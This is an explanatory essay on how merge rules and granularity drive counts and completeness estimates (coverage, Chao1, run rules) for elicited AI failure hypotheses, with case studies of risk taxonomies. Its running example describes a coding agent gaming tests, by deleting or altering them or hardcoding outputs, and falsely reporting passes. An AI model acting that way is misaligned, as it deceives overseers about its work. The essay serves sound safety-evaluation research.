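# How granularity and deduplication decide the count of elicited AI failure hypotheses

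## What is counted when experts or models are asked how an AI system could fail?

An elicited failure hypothesis is a statement of a way an AI system could fail, given by an expert or language model when asked. It can describe a failure that nobody has observed. Developers and auditors collect these hypotheses partly because incident databases contain only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public, as La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues note in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026). They commonly stop collecting when new answers seem to repeat old ones. The result is a list, a count of distinct failures and often a claim that the list is close to complete. The count and the claim both depend on which answers are treated as the same.

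### Four hypotheses about a coding agent

Suppose that a team plans to use a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software on its own. The agent's task will be to make a program pass its tests, and the team asks how it could fail. Four answers come back:

- It deletes the failing tests.
- It changes the tests' expected values.
- It writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.
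- It reports that the tests passed without running them.

Suppose the answers are that an agent could delete tests, alter them, recognise them, or report a pass without running them. One reader may count a single failure, cheating on tests. Another may count two, gaming the tests and false reporting, because an agent that deletes, alters or recognises tests gets a real but meaningless pass, whereas an agent that never ran them has no pass at all. A third may count four, since the acts are plainly different. Each count is a fair reading of the answers. A manager deciding whether the agent may work unsupervised perhaps needs to know only that it cheats, but an engineer needs to know how, because write-protecting the test files will not stop code that recognises the test inputs.

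A *class* is a set of hypotheses counted as one. *Granularity* is how finely the hypotheses are divided, from a few broad classes (coarse) to many narrow ones (fine). A *merge rule* is the stated test for putting two hypotheses in the same class, for instance that both acts give a false picture of the test results. Granularity alone does not determine the classes. Another team could also count two failures by separating the acts that alter the test files (deleting tests, changing expected values) from those that leave the files alone (recognising inputs, reporting without running). The two teams would then report the same number for different classes. Several merge rules are defensible, and the choice depends on what the count is for.

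*Saturation* is the state in which further elicitation yields few or no new classes. Suppose the fifth answer is that the agent marks the failing tests as skipped. A person with four narrow classes would count this as a fifth class and have a reason to keep asking. A person with one broad class would count it as a repeat, and the questioning would look finished. Stopping formulas can quantify either impression, but only after someone has defined the classes.

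Published work does not always make clear what is counted. Delphi studies question a panel of experts in rounds, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes their use of saturation, the point at which further experts add nothing new, as limited and inconsistently defined. Its own definition relies on reasoning categories that the researchers chose beforehand, and both of its panels reached saturation before the last expert. With narrower categories, the last expert might still have added something.

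*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that analyses of past errors tend to conflate: individual error events, the categories researchers sort them into, the underlying failure modes those categories approximate, and the interventions that fix them. Published totals are counts of categories, and Arbuzov and colleagues point out that these counts depend on how finely the taxonomer chose to divide the errors. The problem is worse for elicited hypotheses, because they only describe events that may never occur, so there are no actual events to categorize.

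### How experts produce hypotheses

The most familiar method is the workshop. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) divides it into three stages, in which participants first produce ideas, then group and organise them, and finally propose mitigations. Participants therefore merge ideas in the second stage, and any list shared outside the workshop after that already contains their decisions about which ideas are duplicates.

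The format of the workshop also affects what counts as an entry. Govers and colleagues compared free-form brainstorming with two structured methods. In the Futures Wheel, a team writes the AI use in the centre of a sheet and keeps asking what happens next, through three rings of consequences. In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a person whom the system affects and fills in what that person sees, hears, thinks and feels. A chain of three consequences gives three entries on a wheel, but a participant with a blank sheet could well write the whole chain on one note. Members of free-form groups also have to wait for others to speak and fear judgement, so a group's silence doesn't necessarily mean that its members have run out of ideas.

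Safety engineers use more rigid methods. HAZID (hazard identification) is structured brainstorming, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) it aims to elicit hazards together with possible initiating events, consequences and controls. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), people work through a list of guidewords that prompt them to imagine deviations. In an exercise from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine a system using guidewords such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" and write down the objections to its safety that are not already on record. That last condition is a merge rule, but it is undefined, so the decision-maker has to judge whether an objection is already on record in other words.

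STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) fixes the form of the answers more tightly. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analysts begin with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to which process. Finally, they work out how each command could become unsafe and develop scenarios that would lead to the unsafe command. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, checks each command for four types of unsafe action. Ten commands would therefore give forty places to look for a failure, regardless of how much the resulting entries repeat each other.

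An STPA report also contains several kinds of items that could be counted. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as one hazard that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. A great many concrete scenarios could fall under that one hazard.

In a premortem, the group imagines that the system has already failed badly, and each member writes down why. Members usually write alone before they compare notes, so they don't have to wait for a turn to speak and lose some of their fear of speaking up. But several people may independently describe the same failure, and somebody then has to recognise that the descriptions match.

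### How language models produce hypotheses

A team can give a model the same prompt many times, tell it to answer as different people (personas), or ask models from several companies. These methods take little effort, but they produce duplicates. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reviews work on language models in safety engineering and lists both generic or duplicate entries and missed rare hazards among the recurring problems. The two problems can occur together, so repeated answers are weak evidence that a model has covered the rare cases.

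*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) applies an elaborate version of the persona method to an AI companion chatbot. One starting point is a set of five roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. For each role, a model names others who affect the system or are affected by it, then does the same for each new role. Software merges a new role into an existing one when the similarity of their descriptions reaches a set threshold. The expansion stops when a round adds no new role, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds. Each role then becomes an agent that proposes risks and passes them to other agents through a network.

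This is a small-scale saturation rule, and the threshold is part of it. For the same world outside the software, a strict threshold would keep, say, "parent" and "guardian" apart, producing more agents and probably a longer list of risks, while a lax one would end the search sooner.

### Two published counts

The Zhou study also includes a count from experts. In eight 105-minute workshops, 45 AI practitioners started from scratch and came up with 244 risks of companion chatbots, which Zhou and colleagues call distinct. In describing the workshops, the researchers don't report how many statements there were before merging or how they judged distinctness, so the 244 risks could be the result of merging only a few statements or a great many.

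The researchers did document a later comparison, in which software matched each of the 244 risks to the five most similar risks from the models. This gave over 1,000 pairs, and the researchers checked by hand which pairs meant the same. They found a counterpart for 108 of the 244 risks, or 44%. The other 136 appear to be risks that only people thought of, though that number depends on the reader's judgment and rises with a stricter standard for what counts as the same risk.

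Zhou and colleagues report that their best network raised the novelty of the risks by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale compared with a single prompt, and by 0.5 points compared with personas without a network. However, the evaluation covered only the matched risks, so it excluded any that the models proposed but no practitioner had written down, which is a weakness in a measurement of novelty.

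La Malfa and colleagues report a far larger count. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database and asked for up to five ways in which a workplace AI agent could cause harm in each task. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task out of a possible 10,390 in total. The researchers also call these scenarios distinct, although they don't mention removing duplicates when they describe this step. The total depends largely on how many tasks they fed in, and half as many tasks would presumably have produced about half as many scenarios.

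They then sorted the scenarios, and they do state a rule for this step. The model assigned each generated scenario to the closest category in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. The researchers looked for themes among the scenarios that fitted no category and added new categories for them, also drawing on 233 real cases. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories, and the generated scenarios fall into 14 of the 15. The same corpus therefore contains 8,356 failures if each scenario counts as one, a few dozen if each sub-category does, and 14 if each category does.

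One sub-category holds 1,420 scenarios in which workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. A nurse who no longer checks a diagnosis and a manager who no longer checks a report are probably examples of the same failure for a general policy on oversight, but probably not for the hospital. In the study's quality checks, 45 workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios and found them plausible, at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but they rated each scenario by itself, so their ratings can't be used to identify duplicates.

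### Why hypotheses are harder to merge than observed failures

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a system under test is to show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The method requires each recorded output to contain enough information to decide whether two outputs belong to the same failure class. The paper tries the method on real sessions with coding agents, which come with the conversation, the agent's tool calls and information on the code changes. A language model examined 1,033 sessions with low success scores and described the failures it found, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. Anyone who doubts a grouping can check it against the sessions, but a one-line hypothesis has no session to check.

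For each failure, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, use the run's log to identify the wrong or missing action, when it occurred in the task, the condition that triggered it and the correction that would have prevented it. This separates failures that have the same visible result. A report file may be missing because the agent never tried to save it or because the attempt failed, and the two need different corrections. Huang and colleagues also run the same agent on new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the surroundings. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of three or more such tasks, they treat it as a general tendency of the agent. If it never recurs, they attribute it to the original task.

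The ProbeAgent team merged 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions, a little over two failures per description. La Malfa and colleagues have about 600 scenarios per category in use. We can infer little from this difference about which collection is more varied, because the two teams worked at such different granularities. Merging can go wrong even when the evidence is good. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned, and correctly rejected only 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

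Most of these comparisons can't be made between hypotheses. Suppose an expert writes that a coding agent reports a pass without running the tests. With a log, the team could check whether the agent skipped the tests knowingly, ran the wrong ones, or misread an error message as a success. The expert may have had one of these in mind, or none in particular. A second expert who writes "it claims success falsely" may mean the same thing or something else, and the only way to find out is to ask. Hypotheses also often come without a fix, so the team can't compare them by what would prevent the failures.

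*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a hazard to a concrete harm, but people write down whichever part of the chain comes to mind. The hypothesis "close to a deadline, the agent deletes failing tests and a billing error reaches customers" shares its act with the first of the four hypotheses, its trigger with every other worry about deadlines, and its harm with every other worry about billing. Any of the three could decide its class. Most lists don't separate these parts, but the interview method in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by having developers place the risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

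Real lists contain sentences of this kind. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) discusses one about how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. A language model filed it under misinformation, while the human coders of an established risk repository had filed it under discrimination and toxicity. Both choices are defensible, and switching between them changes the counts for two categories by one entry each.

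Careful writing makes it easier to match a scenario to one failure mode, but some scenarios remain ambiguous. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios, each meant to show one particular failure mode, and had four experts judge each scenario. At least three of the four experts agreed with the intended mode in 21 cases, but four of those scenarios also fitted a second mode. Of the other three, two were moved to a different mode, and the researchers discussed the third. Seven of the 24 scenarios therefore had no single undisputed failure mode.

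Some hypotheses allow a better test for duplicates. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) validates hypotheses about how a change to a model alters its behaviour, then scores each on a shared set of data and groups those whose scores rise and fall together, whatever their wording. The same method could work for the hypothesis that a coding agent will delete tests, since a team can give the agent a task and watch. It is much harder to see how it would work for the hypothesis that a workforce will slowly lose the habit of checking.

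## Can the same hypotheses look both complete and far from complete?

Once a team has sorted its hypotheses into classes, it can calculate how complete the list is. The usual measures all start from the number of hypotheses in each class, so the same hundred hypotheses can have 100% coverage under one merge rule and 32% under another, even when both calculations are correct.

### The accumulation curve and the run rule

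An *accumulation curve* shows how the number of classes grows as answers come in. It rises by one when an answer opens a new class and stays level otherwise, so a flat stretch at the end suggests saturation. The curve's shape also depends on the order of the answers. If a security specialist speaks last in a workshop and opens five new classes, the curve ends with a steep climb, but the same answers may leave a flat ending if she speaks first. Ecologists, who developed many of these methods to count species, remove this effect by averaging over random orders, which gives a smooth *rarefaction curve*. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, note that this curve approaches the true number of species slowly when many species are rare.

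Someone still has to judge when a curve is flat. A *run rule* replaces that judgment by stopping once the last k answers have brought no new class. But short runs of repeats can easily occur by chance. If each answer has a 9% chance of opening a new class, ten answers in a row will all be repeats with probability 0.91^10, or about 39%. To push that probability below 5%, k has to be at least 32. If the chance of a new class is 1%, k has to be at least 299.

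These figures apply to a single block of answers whose length the team fixed in advance. A team that keeps asking until it gets ten repeats in a row will always get them eventually, after about 17 answers on average if the 9% stays constant. Li and colleagues designed their method for testing coding agents to address this problem. Their upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure holds at every point in the testing simultaneously (with a stated probability, such as 95%), so a developer can check it after each session and stop at any time. When the aim was to bring the chance of an unseen failure below 10%, with 538 failure categories and accurate labels, the method stopped after 3,045 sessions on average, far more than the number of answers any workshop produces.

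### Good–Turing coverage

A class with exactly one hypothesis is a *singleton*, and a class with exactly two is a *doubleton*. Their numbers are f1 and f2. *Coverage* is the probability that the next hypothesis falls in a class that is already on the list. For n hypotheses, the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

coverage = 1 − f1/n.

If we remove one of the n hypotheses at random and put it back as the latest answer, it opens a new class only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other hypothesis shares its class. The probability of picking a singleton is f1/n. This is also the expected last step of the accumulation curve, so coverage is one minus that step, as *On species richness and rarefaction* shows.

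The estimate treats hypotheses as independent draws from a fixed source, and elicited answers often aren't. An expert who lists twenty failures won't normally write the same one twice. If the merge rule keeps all twenty apart, her list has twenty singletons and an estimated coverage of 0%, however much of the field she has covered. People in a discussion also tend to avoid repeating each other, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Answers are closer to independent when the members of a premortem write alone, or when they come from separate runs of a model with the same prompt.

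Coverage also describes answers, not failures. At 91% coverage, about nine in ten further answers from the same people or models should be repeats, but the agent could still fail often in ways that none of them would think to mention. Li and colleagues can make a claim about failures because they sample sessions of the agent at work.

Coverage also differs from the share of classes found, although *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), which applies the Good–Turing estimate to answers from language models, describes it as that share. In general, the two are equal only when all classes are equally likely. A list could contain half of all classes and still have 95% coverage if the missing half rarely comes up.

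Counting a class as covered after one mention sets a low bar. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes a measure for deployed machine learning systems that instead sets a minimum number of observations for each state the system may encounter. A team could likewise require two independent mentions before counting a class of failures as covered. By the same argument as before, the chance that the next answer falls in a class with fewer than two mentions so far is about (f1 + 2·f2)/n.

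### Chao1

Coverage concerns only the next answer, whereas *Chao1*, which Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates the smallest plausible total number of classes, including those nobody has mentioned. It uses only the rare classes to estimate how many are unmentioned. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common classes carry almost no information about what is missing, because they are certain to turn up in any reasonable sample.

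Schmitz and Rahmann give a short derivation. Let f0 be the number of unseen classes, and let every class turn up λ times on average in a list of this length. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, there are λ classes seen once for every class never seen, and λ/2 classes seen twice for every class seen once. So f1/f0 is about λ, and f2/f1 is about λ/2. Eliminating λ gives

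f0 ≈ f1²/(2·f2).

Real classes are not equally likely. When their rates differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the expected counts satisfy f1² ≤ f0 × 2·f2, so the formula gives a minimum for f0. It also fails when there are no doubletons, because it then divides by zero. The usual remedy is the bias-corrected form, which *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* uses to count types of immune cells:

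Chao1 = S + f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)),

where S is the number of classes seen.

Schmitz and Rahmann compared many such estimators on real and simulated populations. Simple methods based on singletons gave accurate lower bounds for several mixes of species, but their estimates tended to be too low when species differed greatly in frequency and the sample held only 1% to 5% of the population. Other approaches assume that all ideas are equally likely, or compare two separately made lists, but they also need a merge rule.

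### One hundred hypotheses at three levels

Imagine that a team has 100 hypotheses about its coding agent and sorts them three times. At the broad level, everything that gives a false picture of the test results is one class. At the middle level, altering the test files and reporting a pass without running them are separate. At the fine level, deleting a test and marking it as skipped are separate too. Every broad class is a union of middle classes, and every middle class is a union of fine ones. With invented counts, the results could look like this:

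| Level | Classes (S) | Singletons (f1) | Doubletons (f2) | Coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
| Middle | 30 | 9 | 6 | 91% | about 35 |
| Fine | 80 | 68 | 8 | 32% | about 333 |

At the middle level, Chao1 is 30 + (9 × 8)/(2 × 7), or 30 plus about 5 unseen classes. At the fine level, it is 80 + (68 × 67)/(2 × 9), or 80 plus about 253. The three rows are compatible because nine of the 68 fine singletons are still alone at the middle level, while the other 59 share a middle class with another hypothesis.

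Someone who reads only the broad row would conclude that the team can stop, while someone who reads only the fine row would expect about two in three further answers to be new and conclude that the team has hardly begun. The levels differ just as sharply under the run rule. At the fine level, where coverage is 32%, the chance of ten repeats in a row is about 1 in 90,000, so the team would have to ask many more questions before it could stop. If the team requires two mentions of each class, the chance that the next answer belongs to a class with fewer than two mentions so far is 0% at the broad level, 21% at the middle level and 84% at the fine level.

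Even the 100% is only an estimate. The usual interpretation, given in the B-cell study, is that undetected species are unlikely when every known species has turned up at least twice. But a seventh broad class that accounts for 1% of answers would be absent from a list of 100 about 37% of the time, and the missing class could be a serious one, such as leaking customers' passwords.

The choice of formula also matters, mostly at the fine level. Schmitz and Rahmann list a total based on coverage, S divided by 1 − f1/n, and two "jackknife" estimates, S + f1 and S + 2·f1 − f2. At the middle level these give 33, 39 and 42 classes, and the uncorrected Chao1 gives 37, all close to the 35 in the table. At the fine level they give 250, 148 and 208, and the uncorrected Chao1 gives 369, so 333 should not be taken as a measurement of how many fine classes exist. Coverage is more stable, since a variant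 that also uses doubletons changes both the 91% and the 32% by less than 0.2 percentage points.

At the extremes, the numbers contain no information about the agent. If every hypothesis goes into one class called "the agent fails", coverage reaches 100% with the second answer. If every hypothesis is its own class, coverage is 0% and the coverage-based estimate of the total is undefined, as McCabe and colleagues point out for model answers. The bias-corrected Chao1 estimator still gives a total, which for 100 hypotheses that are all different is 100 + (100 × 99)/2, or 5,050. It would give the same total for any 100 statements on any subject, provided no two counted as the same.

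### Why merging never lowers coverage

With any other invented counts, coverage would still have risen or stayed the same as the classes became broader. The proof requires only that every coarse class be a union of fine ones.

A hypothesis that is alone in its coarse class is also alone in its fine class, because everything in its fine class is also in its coarse class. The number of singletons, f1, is therefore no larger at the coarse level than at the fine level. Since the number of hypotheses, n, is the same at both levels, 1 − f1/n is at least as large at the coarse level as at the fine level.

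The same logic applies to the run rule. If no earlier answer was in an answer's coarse class, none was in its fine class either. Every answer that opens a coarse class therefore also opens a fine one, and the coarse accumulation curve rises only where the fine curve does. When the last k answers have opened no fine class, they have opened no coarse class either, so a team with coarse classes stops no later than a team with fine ones.

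This is true of the real probabilities as well as the estimates, since an answer that adds a new coarse class must also add a new fine one. A broad list may therefore be close to complete at its own level, where completeness is easier to reach. Li and colleagues make a related point about their own method, that valid procedures may be able to stop sooner with a very coarse taxonomy. But a developer who wants to report high coverage can also get it by merging classes until no singletons remain, without collecting any more answers.

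The proof does not cover classifications that cut across each other, such as one by the agent's act and another by the circumstances that trigger it. For example, if one rule sorts six hypotheses into three classes of two, coverage is 100%. A different rule might put five of them in one class and the sixth in a class of its own, which lowers coverage to 83% even though there are fewer classes. So the number of classes alone is a poor guide to how strict a completeness claim is.

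The proof also doesn't apply if a team changes its classes halfway through. Li and colleagues require that adding failures to the history never turns a seen failure back into an unseen one. A team breaks this condition if it starts with one class for cheating on tests and splits it into four after the tenth example, because an act that once counted as a repeat may now count as new. Splitting the class may be sensible, but the team then has to re-sort the earlier answers before it calculates anything.

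### When merging raises the estimated total

Chao1 behaves less regularly than coverage. A list of 100 hypotheses might have ten singletons, five doubletons and ten classes of eight. The estimated number of unseen classes is then (10 × 9)/(2 × 6), or 7.5. If the team decides that the five doubletons are the same failure and merges them into one class of ten, the list has four fewer classes. It still has ten singletons, so its coverage stays at 90%. But the number of doubletons, f2, falls from five to zero, and the estimated number of unseen classes rises to (10 × 9)/(2 × 1), or 45. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of classes rises from 32.5 to 66.

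The jump happens because doubletons are the formula's only evidence that rare classes have begun to repeat. Ten singletons and five doubletons suggest that they have, whereas ten singletons and no doubletons suggest a long tail of classes that people have mentioned once or not at all.

The real number of unseen classes cannot have gone up. Each unseen coarse class contains at least one unseen fine class, so there are never more unseen coarse classes than unseen fine ones. Both 7.5 and 45 are minimums, so strictly they do not contradict each other. But the team has learned nothing new about its agent, and the whole increase comes from how it filed ten hypotheses it already had.

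This case is contrived, because a merge that catches every doubleton and no singleton would be unusual. If the team merges two singletons instead, f1 falls to 8, f2 rises to 6, and the estimate drops from 7.5 to 4. Most merging probably lowers the estimate, as it does in the three-level example. Still, the direction of a change in Chao1 does not reliably show whether the classes became broader or narrower. With so few doubletons, one or two decisions about duplicates can change the estimate substantially.

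### Prompt fragments grouped two ways

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) show the effect of granularity on real text in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, though they study fragments of prompts rather than failure hypotheses. A fragment is a short instruction such as "no filler words". They wanted to find the best prompt for a task and estimate how much a longer search could improve it, so they needed to know how many useful fragments the search had missed. They treated each kind of fragment as a species and applied the Good–Turing and Chao1 formulas.

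Each of five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing language models) had three separate runs of 60 fragments, or 180 per benchmark. Software then grouped the fragments by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The score ranges from 0 for texts with no word in common to 1 for texts with identical sets of words. The software grouped the same fragments twice, once with a threshold of 0.5 and once with a threshold of 0.25.

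Two hypotheses about the coding agent, "It deletes the failing tests" and "It changes the tests' expected values", contain eight distinct words between them. They share three, "it", "the" and "tests" (ignoring the apostrophe), so their overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. A threshold of 0.25 puts them in the same class, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps them apart. The 0.5 threshold is very strict for short texts, because two five-word statements need four words in common to reach it, but only two to reach 0.25.

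At 0.5, nearly every fragment was its own class, and the estimated chance that the next fragment would be new stayed near 1, so the supply of fragments looked endless. At 0.25, the same fragments gave limited totals, with Chao1 estimates of about 191 classes for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions.

The total number of classes can be limited while the list of those found is still far from complete. A search that produced 180 fragments can have found at most 180 classes, so an estimate of 550 leaves at least 370 unseen. Even for HoVer, where the rate of new classes fell fastest, at least 11 were missing, and probably more, since some of the 180 fragments shared a class. The coarser threshold therefore changed the conclusion from no visible limit to a limited total, but the search on IFBench was still far from reaching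 that total.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether a space of fragments saturates is a property of granularity, "not of the task". The evidence that granularity matters is strong, but ruling out the task seems too strong, because HoVer and IFBench differ almost threefold at the same threshold. The curves also differed between tasks in another analysis, which grouped fragments by meaning. Spangher and colleagues sort those curves into ones that close, ones that settle at a steady rate of novelty and ones that keep climbing. A better reading is that changing the granularity can reverse the verdict for a given task, but tasks also differ at the same granularity.

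### Other reasons for the estimate to change

These totals depend on which model proposes the answers as well as on granularity. Spangher and colleagues estimated 337 classes when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed the fragments, and 1,061 when a much stronger model did. The stronger model can presumably produce fragments that the smaller one never would, so each total reflects only what one model can produce. Likewise, a team that asks one model for failure hypotheses until they repeat learns only about the hypotheses that model can produce.

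The estimate also changes when the source stays the same. The 337 classes come from pooled runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. When the researchers left out one run at a time, the total varied from 159 to 498. They also resampled whole runs at random, which gave lower limits of 23 for the number of classes and zero for the chance that the next fragment would be new. I would not put much weight on the 23, because a run that enters the pool twice makes all of its fragments look like repeats. The range from 159 to 498 is harder to dismiss. If totals for the other benchmarks are as unstable, part of the gap between 191 and 550 could be due to chance.

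More runs would narrow that range, and more models would widen the supply of fragments, but someone would still have to set the granularity by choosing between 0.25 and 0.5.

Coarse classes can also hide the more useful items. On four of the five benchmarks, prompt fragments that the search found only once improved prompts more than fragments it found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gain in score was 0.027 for fragments found once and 0.004 for those found three or more times. These measurements are noisy, and prompt fragments may be a poor guide to failures. But if rare failure hypotheses are also more useful than common ones, merging the singletons into larger classes raises coverage by removing the entries the team most needs to see.

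### The objection from paraphrase

Word overlap is a crude test of whether two texts mean the same thing. "It reports that the tests passed without running them" and "It claims success falsely" may describe the same failure, but they share only the word "it". They contain twelve distinct words in total, so their overlap is 1/12, or about 0.08, and neither threshold would merge them. A *missed merge* is a failure to join two hypotheses that are the same under the intended merge rule. Missed merges create false singletons, which lower coverage and usually raise Chao1. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their curves upper bounds on novelty.

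Word overlap also errs in the other direction. "It deletes the failing tests" and "It skips the failing tests" share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, so both thresholds would join them. If an engineer wants to count deleting and skipping separately, this is a *false merge*, which joins hypotheses that differ under the intended rule. False merges make novelty look too low. The curves are upper bounds only if missed merges outweigh false ones, which is plausible at 0.5 and less certain at 0.25.

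Biologists have a similar problem with false singletons. Errors in reading DNA can make one species look like several, and Schmitz and Rahmann note that researchers often remove singletons for this reason. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* describes a gentler correction, which estimates the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, then removes the surplus at random. This correction depends on those counts being reliable, which is doubtful for hypotheses because paraphrases can split a class of six into two classes of three as easily as they can split off a singleton. Deleting all singletons would be worse, since the estimated coverage would then always be 100%.

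The objection does show that the near-total novelty at 0.5 is not evidence that models have an endless supply of different ideas for prompts, because much of it may be the same ideas in other words. But the proof about coverage holds however the classes are formed, as long as each coarse class is a union of fine ones, so it also applies to classes that careful readers form by meaning. Those readers would catch the paraphrases, but they would still have to decide whether deleting a test and skipping it are one failure or two.

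## How does the level of the taxonomy change the verdict?

A taxonomy can count deleting a test and skipping it as one failure at a broad level and as two at the level below. Anyone who claims that a collection is complete therefore has to say at which level. The last new broad class never appears after the last new narrow one, as proved earlier, so a collection can stop gaining broad classes while it still gains narrow ones. Several real collections show this pattern, partly because of rules their makers set.

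### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that researchers extract from published documents, such as government reports and journal papers. They built it because people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository*. The researchers link every entry to its source and sort it into one of seven domains, such as misinformation, and then into a subdomain. The counts below come from the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) and *Repository Update* (2025), and the exact latest total comes from Slattery and colleagues.

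| Version | Documents | Risks | Domains | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 2024) | 43 | about 770 | 7 | 23 |
| 2 (December 2024) | 56 | over 1,000 | 7 | 23 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 65 | over 1,600 | 7 | 24 |
| 4 (December 2025) | 74 | 1,725 | 7 | 24 |

After the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, 31 more documents brought no new domain and one new subdomain, multi-agent risks. According to the repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, this subdomain covers conflict or collusion between AI systems and failures that cascade through them. The first version, from August 2024, therefore already had every domain and 23 of the 24 subdomains, but less than half of the entries.

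The growth at the bottom level of the taxonomy is weaker evidence of new risks than it looks. Each entry belongs to one document, so two documents that both warn of privacy leaks add two entries. The total of 1,725 is therefore not a count of distinct risks, and it will keep rising as long as the researchers add documents. The total also depends on how much detail they copy from each document. One of the 13 documents added in version 2 divides AI risk into more than 300 categories, but all 13 together added only about 300 entries, so the researchers probably did not copy that one at its finest level.

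The entry counts also don't show whether growth is slowing. Version 1 had about 18 entries per document. Based on the announced additions, the documents new in versions 2, 3 and 4 added about 23, 67 and 22 entries each. But those additions are rough, because together they come to about 1,870 entries, well above the actual total. The totals suggest that the last nine documents added between 6 and 14 entries each.

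The top of the taxonomy is stable partly because of the coding rule. From version 2 on, one person extracts and codes the entries, places each in the most appropriate existing category and refers unclear cases to the team. The researchers described revising the categories as a stretch goal for 2025. A coder with 23 subdomains to choose from will usually find one that roughly fits, so a risk from interacting AI systems could be filed under "lack of capability or robustness" for some time before anyone saw a need for a new category.

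The repository's other classification could never have turned out incomplete, because each of its three criteria has an "other" option for risks that fit nowhere else. It sorts risks by who causes them (AI, human or other), by intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and by timing (before deployment, after deployment or other).

Individual documents were much less complete than the pool. When the repository launched, its source documents covered an average of 34% of the 23 subdomains, or about eight, as ITPro reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The broadest covered 70%, and none covered them all. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since a document about one kind of system doesn't need to cover every subdomain. Still, a team could have run out of new ideas while its document left most of the subdomains empty.

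### How 150 traces produced 14 failure modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied observed failures, but they explicitly claim saturation and describe how they reached it. They collected 150 traces, the records of single runs, from five systems in which several language-model agents divide a task and exchange messages. The systems worked on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and six experts each spent more than 20 hours on them.

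The experts used *grounded theory*, a method from social research. Readers label what they see without a preset list, compare each new case with their existing labels, and stop at saturation, when new cases no longer add labels. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

Those 14 modes may differ from the list that had saturated, because three annotators adjusted the list's granularity after the reading. They independently labelled five traces using a draft of the taxonomy, discussed their disagreements, then changed definitions and added, merged or removed modes. After three such rounds, on 15 traces in all, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

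A kappa of 0.88 shows that the three annotators apply the labels in nearly the same way, but it could be just as high if they had all overlooked the same kind of failure. The same is true of the kappa of 0.79 on two further systems, which Cemri and colleagues take as evidence that the taxonomy works on other systems without modification.

The frequency of each mode gives a better idea of what 150 traces could have missed. Cemri and colleagues later had a language model label 1,642 traces with the 14 modes. The most common mode, repeating steps, made up 15.7% of the failures, and the rarest, withholding information from another agent, made up 0.85%. If each of the 150 traces had contained one failure, there would be about a 28% chance that none of them showed a mode with a 0.85% share. Traces often contain several failures, which lowers that chance, but an undiscovered mode could be rarer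 than 0.85%, which would raise it. The smallest of the three categories has a share of about 23.5%, so 150 traces would almost certainly include it.

So the evidence for completeness is strong for the three categories and only moderate for the 14 modes. The larger collection adds little to this evidence, because the researchers asked the model which of the 14 modes occurred in each trace, so a fifteenth would have been hard to detect. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive.

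### A saturation curve at two levels

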